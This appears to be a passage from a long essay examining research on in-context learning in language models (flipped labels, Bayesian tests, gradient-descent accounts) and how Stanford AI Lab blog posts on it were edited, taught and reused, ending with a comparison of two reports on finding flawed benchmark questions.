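Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to override what it learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored models against the normal labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would score far below 50%. One of OpenAI's larger models, text-davinci-002, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and small models hardly changed their answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further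 on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning labels like "Foo" and "Bar" but less likely to follow flipped ones. Tengyu Ma, who had helped develop the Bayesian theory, was a co-author.

Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. Kossen and colleagues disagreed, because in their experiments smaller models also moved towards the flipped labels, while large ones remained less certain than with normal labels and stopped improving as the prompt grew. The figures for text-davinci-002 are compatible with this. Its score did not drop all the way to the 9.7% expected from a complete switch, so it had largely but not fully adopted the new rule.

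Kossen and colleagues also ran probably the cleanest test of learning something new. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. A model may know in general what it means to recognize an author, but these messages were not in its training data. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the Llama 2 models improved with more examples. A theory in which the model knows a general kind of task and fills in the details from the prompt can explain this, but one in which the prompt selects from a list of complete tasks can't.

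### Tests of Bayesian behavior

A different experiment by Kossen and colleagues comes closer than any of these to a direct test of whether models update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. They used normal labels in the first half of a prompt and flipped labels in the second, or the reverse. A Bayesian reasoner who assumed that one concept governed the whole prompt should reach the same conclusion either way, since the total evidence is the same. The models instead favored whichever rule was closer to the question.

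Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, developed a more formal test for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Bayesian predictions for such data must have the martingale property:

```
p(Z_(n+1) = z | z_1, ..., z_n) = p(Z_(n+k) = z | z_1, ..., z_n)   for every k > 0
```

Here z_1 to z_n are the observations so far. The equation requires the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 15 of 50 flips, and every bias was equally likely at first. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 16/52, or 30.8%. If that flip is heads, the forecast for the one after it rises to 17/53, and if it is tails, it falls to 16/53. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, these two forecasts average to exactly 16/52,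 because imagining the next flip adds no information.

A language model can fail this test by drifting as it generates more data. Falck and colleagues showed models 50 simulated coin flips and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, Llama 2, Mistral and the GPT-3 models mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

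That conclusion is too broad. The martingale property applies only if the model treats the data as exchangeable, and text usually isn't. In Xie's theory, for example, the concept behind a prompt might be biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation comes later, so even an exact Bayesian would give different forecasts for the next token and the one after it. Small errors also accumulate over long runs, and a 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps. Falck and colleagues recognized this and relied mainly on short runs, so accumulated error is less likely to explain the failures on bell-curve data. The results count against treating a model's outputs as sound statistical inference from independent data, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference about what kind of document a prompt is.

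Small models trained from scratch come much closer to the Bayesian ideal. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on collections of simple tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of colored balls, and the model predicts the next draw. They compared the models with two Bayesian strategies. The memorizing predictor assumes that the urn is one of those seen in training and averages over those urns, weighted by posterior probability. The generalizing predictor allows any mix of colors, so it mostly counts how often each color has been drawn.

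The strategies can make very different predictions. Suppose the training urns were 30% and 90% red, and a new urn is 70% red. With enough draws, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 90% urn, while the generalizing predictor's estimate approaches 70%.

The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they often generalized first and switched to memorizing with longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a trade-off in which memorizing fits the training tasks better but is more complex, and complexity matters less as training data accumulate. Their formula, a weighted average of the two strategies with three fitted parameters, predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly.

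This also suggests a better explanation of Rong's result than composition alone. A model that has seen enough different tasks can behave as though its prior covers tasks it has never seen. The GINC models failed on new concepts, but they had trained on only five. These experiments used small networks and artificial data, so it is still a guess that ordinary text pushes a large language model towards the generalizing strategy in the same way.

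Language models don't necessarily apply Bayes' rule to an unfamiliar problem, even when it is appropriate. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights over five rounds and is shown after each round which one the user preferred. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's choices at close to the chance rate of one in three. Agreement was 69% for a version trained on the user's true choices and 84% for a version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong about the user.

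Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions. Copying these internal states from the Bayesian-trained version into the other made its choices more Bayesian. So a model can acquire something like a posterior and use it, but Gemma 2 had not gained that ability on this task from ordinary pretraining. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the GPT-4 in Falck's tests are both far behind the leading models of late 2026, so neither result is a good guide to how those models would perform.

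### Gradient descent inside the model

In the main rival account, a model runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces error. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues developed theories in which a transformer adjusts a small implicit model in a similar way while it reads the prompt, leaving its own parameters unchanged. Dai and colleagues reported similarities between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning on real datasets. Pan and colleagues point out that this account assumes that correct input-output pairs matter.

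The accounts therefore differ most clearly over random labels. A learner that relied only on the examples would learn nothing from random labels, whereas a model that recognizes a familiar task could still do well. On a truly new mapping, the learning-algorithm account predicts improvement with more examples, while the Bayesian account predicts it only if the model's prior gives that mapping some probability. Small models still perform well with random labels, which favors recognition, but large models' success with abstract labels is easier to explain as learning. Neither account easily explains the plateau on flipped labels, because enough consistent examples should eventually outweigh any preference that isn't absolute.

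In other cases, the two accounts describe the same behavior. Suppose each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and the weights come from a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1. The best Bayesian estimate of the weights is then the ridge estimator, a standard method in statistics:

```
w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

X contains the example inputs, y contains the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. With one input variable, noise variance 1 and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the estimate is 10/6, or about 1.67. An ordinary best-fit line would have a slope of 2, but the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

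Gradient descent can find the same number by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.05, it moves to 0.5, then 0.85, and eventually to 1.67. At that point, testing the model's predictions could not distinguish the two accounts. But if the network could take only two steps, it would output 0.85 and appear to do Bayesian inference poorly.

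Wurgaft and colleagues used this setting as one of their three, and in it the generalizing predictor is the ridge estimator. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved a related equivalence between adjusting a model's parameters to a context and adapting to it implicitly, but only for squared error, fixed features and linear outputs. Bayesian inference can thus describe what a model computes while gradient descent describes how it does so, at least in simple cases, which may not include large language models.

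If in-context learning worked just like fine-tuning, the two should generalize alike. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters, which learned artificial languages from as many as 1,024 sample strings. When the models had only partly learned a language, they assigned similar probabilities to new strings under both methods. These probabilities diverged as the models learned the language better. The choice of tokens also affected in-context learning, even when the grammar was the same, but had little effect on fine-tuning.

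The gradient-descent account could still be right, since an implicit model inside a transformer could be much simpler than the transformer. But a general learning algorithm should work about equally well whatever symbols it receives, so the dependence on particular tokens suggests that pretraining still shapes what a model can learn from a prompt, even when the language is new to it.

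## How the posts were edited, distributed and reused

Andrey Kurenkov and Michelle Lee signed the post that launched the Stanford AI Lab blog in November 2018. The blog aimed to reach a general audience, and some later posts suit that aim because they open with everyday problems. One begins with the number of people who die of infections caught in hospital, and another with the time drivers lose in traffic.

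In their guidelines for contributors, the Stanford AI Lab blog's editors describe a narrower audience. They define a "broad audience" as anyone who works in AI or has some basic knowledge of it, and they ask authors to make posts understandable at least to people in other subfields. The posts on language models suit this audience better than the one the blog aimed for at launch. Xie and Min, for example, use "KL divergence" and "marginalization" without defining them.

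### From paper to post

The blog accepts posts about recent papers with at least one co-author from the lab's faculty or affiliated faculty. Authors should publish the post within about six months of presenting the paper at a conference, although a post about a longer line of work can include older material. The paper must have passed peer review or be going through it. If it is only a public preprint, the lead researcher or a blog editor has to approve it.

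The guidelines and the instructions in the Stanford AI Lab code repository describe these steps:

1. The authors email the editors to check that their paper is suitable.
2. They write a draft in Google Docs, either as a full-length post or as a short teaser.
3. One or two editors comment on structure, clarity, grammar and typos, and the authors revise the draft, usually once or twice.
4. The authors convert the text to Markdown, a simple format for web pages, and submit it with its images through GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code.
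5. The editors publish the post, typically within a few days, and announce it on their mailing list and on Twitter. Authors can suggest the wording of the tweet.

The editors prefer animations to still images and images to text, and they encourage authors to link to their code. They also tell authors not to criticize other research or research organizations, because the blog exists to showcase work, not publish opinion. Xie and Min listed the limits of their own theory at length, but they didn't mention the study by Yoo and colleagues, which had challenged the random-label result in May 2022. It's unclear whether the policy influenced this omission. The guidelines now use the 2025 memorization post as a model, so the editors have revised them since 2022, and the earlier rules may have been different.

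The editors' comments are not a substitute for peer review. The ICLR conference had accepted Xie's theoretical paper, but the blog did not require an expert to check the post's argument that Min's experiments supported the theory. In the post, Xie and Min thank eleven people for their comments, including Yasaman Razeghi, whose arithmetic study Xie and Min had reinterpreted as evidence for the theory, and Megha Srivastava, whom the blog lists as an editor.

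The Stanford AI Lab team page lists a faculty adviser, Dorsa Sadigh, and five editors: Srivastava, Jacob Schreiber, Drew Hudson, Ruhana Azam and James Burgess. It doesn't give the editors' positions, so it isn't clear whether students run the board.

### Who read the posts

Readers can follow the blog through email, Twitter or RSS. The Stanford AI Lab's subscription page doesn't list subscriber numbers, and the lab doesn't seem to have published readership figures elsewhere. At least one other website hosts a copy of the 2022 post, so the lab's own traffic figures would miss some readers.

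Citations of the two underlying papers don't show how many people read the posts, because many researchers cite a paper without having seen a blog post about it, and many blog readers never write anything that would cite the paper. The documented cases of reuse show more about what people took from the posts, but there are too few to estimate the size of the audience.

### In the classroom

The fullest reuse was in a Princeton course in 2022. Sam Liang and Kexin Jin, in *Towards Understanding In-context Learning*, took several figures from the 2022 post, along with its definition of a concept and its idea that a model uses the prompt to "locate" one. They then worked through the mathematics in Xie's paper, starting with an example of their own. Suppose that half of the pretraining documents follow a financial-sentiment concept and half follow a news-topics concept. The probability of any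 sentence is then:

```
p(sentence) = ½ p(sentence | sentiment) + ½ p(sentence | topics)
```

Liang and Jin kept the theory's assumptions and asked the class whether they were realistic. Their suggested answer was that the mixture of hidden Markov models was realistic "to some extent", and that the assumption of a perfect fit to the pretraining text was approximately true. The second part is too generous, because Reizinger and colleagues later showed that a model can come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit and still fail to learn in context.

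They also said the hidden Markov assumption was necessary, citing the GINC experiments that removed structure from the training data. But those experiments show only that the mixture of structured concepts mattered, because they did not compare hidden Markov models with any other way of generating structured text.

After a slide on GINC's failure with new concepts, Liang and Jin showed a link to Rong's 2021 post under the word "However", so students saw the main counterexample alongside the theory. They ended with five possible class projects. Four came from the open questions at the end of the 2022 post, such as how to include model size in the theory. They added the fifth, which was to study prompts whose examples differ in length.

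Mohit Iyyer's University of Massachusetts lecture *Understanding in-context learning* (Iyyer, 2023) used much less of the post. He credited it for an illustration at the start and took the random-label results directly from Min's paper. He pointed out that the experiments covered only simple tasks and left it unclear how examples affect longer, generated answers. He also told students that follow-up work "tells a different story", citing Yoo's study and another in which random explanations in the prompt made a model's step-by-step reasoning worse.

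To explain how a model uses its examples, Iyyer presented the rival theory of Akyürek and colleagues. His slides do not mention Bayesian inference. A link to the 2022 post is therefore poor evidence that a lecturer accepted its explanation, or even taught it.

Reuses of the post also tended to omit Xie and Min's restriction to few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few examples. In a footnote, Xie and Min mention a broader definition of in-context learning, under which a model predicts the next token better as it sees more of the preceding text, but they set it aside. Liang and Jin, and Iyyer, simply define in-context learning as learning a task from examples. *Recent Advances in In-Context Learning* (He, 2023), a set of slides for a talk, defines it the same way and borrows the sentence to which Xie and Min had attached the footnote.

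This simplification does little harm in a lecture on prompting, but it can mislead students who go on to read the theoretical literature. Riechers and colleagues, for example, proved their result for the broader definition.

### On forums and in a magazine

Developers shared Rong's 2021 post, but there is little sign that they discussed it. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread titled *Stanford AI Lab: Putting GPT-3's In-context Learning to paces* received nine likes. One person thanked the poster and pointed to Stanford's long report on foundation models, but nobody commented on Rong's results. Devtalk, another developer forum, has a thread with the post's title, *Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-context Learning*, and its opening lines. Neither the 2021 post nor the 2022 one seems to have prompted a thread on Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers.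 Encyclopedia articles on in-context learning seem to rely on research papers rather than on the posts.

On a forum where many people interested in AI safety write, someone wanted to know how a model identifies which task to do. Another user recommended the 2022 post and a paper on why language models help with other tasks. The first person replied that the links would greatly improve their understanding.

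A longer review on the same forum compared several explanations of in-context learning. The reviewer used a figure from Rong's post and quoted a definition of in-context learning as "a mysterious emergent behaviour", attributing it to "Xie et al. (2022)". The definition matches the summary at the top of Xie and Min's post, but the reviewer used the same label for Xie's paper, so anyone counting references would count this use of the post as a citation of the paper.

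Xie and colleagues trained small networks with GPT-2's architecture on GINC, but the reviewer wrote that they had found in-context learning in GPT-2 itself, and argued that GPT-2 was not a toy model. The review includes criticism of the theory's assumptions, but it gives the idea of locating concepts a significance that Xie and Min never claimed. The reviewer reasoned that in-context learning is less likely to give models unintended goals if they only locate what they learned in training than if they run a learning algorithm of their own. This inference is weak because in simple cases Bayesian inference and gradient descent can describe the same computation.

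The Gradient's review kept more of the theory. It covers the hidden Markov models, the assumption of a perfect fit and the objections by Poesia and Huszár. The reviewer linked to the 2022 post twice, once for the claim that in-context learning can compete with models trained on much more labeled data and once for the connection between the two papers.

Even so, the reviewer left out some qualifications. The reviewer summarized Min's results as showing that the inputs, the set of outputs and the format matter in a prompt, but omitted Xie and Min's point that a correct input-output mapping can still help, especially when it is rare in the pretraining text. The reviewer also defended the theory by saying that Bayesian inference "may yet explain some forms of extrapolation". This is very close to a sentence in the 2022 post, so it is probably not an independent judgment, but it omits the post's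 condition that a concept be treated as a combination of several hidden variables.

The magazine also published an interview with Min, who took a firmer position than she and Xie had in the post. She said that if learning means gaining a new ability, it requires updates to the model's parameters, and whatever happens in the prompt is a consequence of earlier learning. The reviewer found the idea of locating abilities intuitive but declined to take a side, partly because Wei and colleagues had found that large models could follow flipped labels.

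### The same research for two audiences

In December 2025, two Stanford outlets explained the same study within a week of each other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find flawed questions in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A question may be ambiguous, its answer key may be wrong, or the grading software may reject a correct answer because of its format.

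The Stanford AI Lab post of December 13 describes the method. The researchers used results from CRFM's HELM to make a table with a 1 for each question a model answered correctly and a 0 otherwise. On a sound benchmark, models that do well overall should be more likely to get any particular question right. If a question's scores don't correlate positively with the total scores, the question may be flawed. For example, when the answer key is wrong, the best models may lose a point for giving the right answer. A language model can check the questions first, before human experts review them.

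To follow all of this, a reader needs to understand correlation and know something about how researchers evaluate models. The post gives formulas for its two measures of success:

```
Precision@k = flawed questions among the top k flagged / k
Sensitivity(k) = flawed questions among the top k flagged / all flawed questions
```

However, it mentions tetrachoric correlation, sufficient statistics and Fleiss' kappa without defining them, and it refers readers to the paper for the proofs.

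Andrew Myers's news article for Stanford HAI, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (December 8, 2025), can be read without knowing statistics. Myers explains what a benchmark is, quotes two of the researchers and describes how bad scores can lead developers to waste money or hold back a good model. Both pieces cite DeepSeek-R1, which rose from third-lowest to second place on one benchmark after the researchers removed the effect of its flawed questions, but they differ on several basic facts.

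| Point | Stanford AI Lab post | Stanford HAI article |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of material | Nine benchmarks, some with thousands of questions | Thousands of benchmarks |
| Meaning of the 5% figure | Flawed questions in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark | Invalid benchmarks |
| Meaning of the 84% figure | The highest precision on any of the nine benchmarks | Precision across the nine benchmarks |
| Sign of a flawed question | Its results do not fit the models' other results | Unusually many models get it wrong |

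The post is more reliable on these points. In the paper's abstract, Truong and colleagues refer to thousands of benchmark questions, not thousands of benchmarks. A LinkedIn text by Truong (2025), which Stanford Data Science reposted, also gives the precision as "up to 84%". The researchers measured precision on the top 50 flagged questions in each benchmark, so the best result means that 42 of the 50 were flawed. The difference in the last row matters most for understanding the method, because many models can fail a question that is sound but hard.

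Stanford University's main news site also reproduced the errors when it republished Myers's text as *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025), and it repeated the claim about thousands of benchmarks below the headline.

The Stanford AI Lab post gives inconsistent error rates for GSM8K. Its introduction gives the rate as 5%, or 88 flawed questions, but its results section lists those 88 out of 997 questions, which is nearly 9%.
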